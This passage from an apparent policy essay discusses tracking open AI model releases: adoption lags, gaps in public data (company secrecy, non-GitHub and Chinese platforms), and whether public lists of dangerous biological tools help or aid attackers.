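Spaces increasingly use models that are at least a year old. (This is the model's age when the Space was created, since nobody recorded when each Space began using a model.) A government that counts users only in the first few months after a release could therefore miss much of a model's eventual influence. The delay also suggests that a safeguard introduced a year after release, such as a warning to companies that host demonstrations, could still reach some users before they start using the model.

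Models that other developers had built on were much more likely to appear in Spaces. Among the most visible quarter of models, measured by downloads and likes, 6% of those with no recorded derivatives were in a Space, compared with 81% of those with many. Wang and colleagues caution that this is an association. A good model may attract both kinds of use without either causing the other.

The same problem affects research on whether open code helps ideas spread. *Open-Source AI Community as "Trading Zone"* (Gao, Yoo and Schecter, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Kang and colleagues in which papers with open-source models received 20% more citations per month than papers without. As with the AI conference papers, this doesn't show that the code caused the extra citations, and citations mostly show only that researchers noticed a paper. An official who wants to know whether companies or criminals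 have adopted a model needs other evidence, such as surveys of companies and reports of misuse.

### What public data leave out

Company secrecy leaves the biggest gap in the record. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out those that used unusually large amounts of computing power for their time. University labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers were building around 81%.

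Publishing a paper can help a company recruit or stop a rival from patenting an idea, but it also gives competitors free knowledge. Since companies now build most of the largest models, what they choose to publish determines how much of the most advanced work a tracker can see. If a company never publicly describes an architecture, a tracker has no paper from which to start a search. A company may also finish a model long before announcing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

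Universities produce most of the biology models that Epoch AI found, but Epoch AI says it has limited insight into what drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves. It also excluded papers that it would have had to buy individually, apparently about 165 of them.

The record also misses code outside GitHub. In the data that Gao and colleagues took from Papers with Code, 99.2% of the repositories linked to papers were on GitHub, and they dropped 884 that were elsewhere. The share of all research code on GitHub may be lower, because the catalogue's software scanned GitHub for links and so was most likely to find them there.

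Chinese developers can also publish code on Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub, and weights on ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba. A tracker that covers only GitHub and Hugging Face will miss models published only on Gitee or ModelScope. If a developer later copies a model to Hugging Face, the tracker will record the date of the copy, and a study of how quickly China catches up with the US will make Chinese developers look slower than they were. English search terms could also miss papers in Chinese.

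The gaps in the record are not random, because large companies and others with a reason to hide their work are the least likely to appear in it. The entry "no open implementation" is therefore too strong. An official could see what was checked if the entry instead read "none found on GitHub or Hugging Face by 1 December 2026".

### Is tracking worth doing?

The main argument for tracking is that it could give people time to prepare. If officials learn that outsiders have rebuilt most of a restricted biological tool but haven't trained it, they can still ask the developers to control access to the finished version. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed doing this by matching the level of access to a tool's risk and checking whether users are legitimate. For hacking, early warning gives companies time to fix their software. The Decoder's *Open-weight models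 now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Sceptics can answer that a tracker mostly records releases nobody can undo. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that once weights are available for download, nobody can withdraw every copy or ensure that every copy gets safety updates. Zakaria makes the same point about biological tools. An official who learns of a dangerous model from its Hugging Face page is too late to stop the release.

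I think this means tracking can't contain a model after release, but it has other uses. Governments can protect the things a model might be used to attack, or control the physical materials a weapon requires, as NTIA suggested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation because prevention may fail.

A record of past releases can also help officials decide about the next one. According to the 2025 safety report, there was a broad consensus that officials should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already get. Nobody can estimate that without a reliable list of what is already available. The test could also miss a long series of releases that each add a little risk but together add a lot. A dated record would at least let officials see the total.

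The other worry is that a public list of dangerous tools would save an attacker some work. An attacker could already find most of these tools in published papers, but a search returns thousands of tools, and an expert ranking would show which few are worth the trouble.

The organisations that make these lists have taken the worry seriously. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Global Risk Index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. Epoch AI left the information on safeguards out of its published database, but researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. RAND is building an observatory that will put summaries on a public website and share the detailed assessments only with governments RAND trusts.

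Secrecy prevents outside scientists from checking whether the 13 red tools deserve their rating. Still, it seems sensible to publish the links between papers and code but withhold the ranking of tools by their usefulness for misuse. The links are already public and do most good when anyone can correct them, while the ranking has few legitimate readers. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools, so they could learn of a problem before release without anyone publishing a list.
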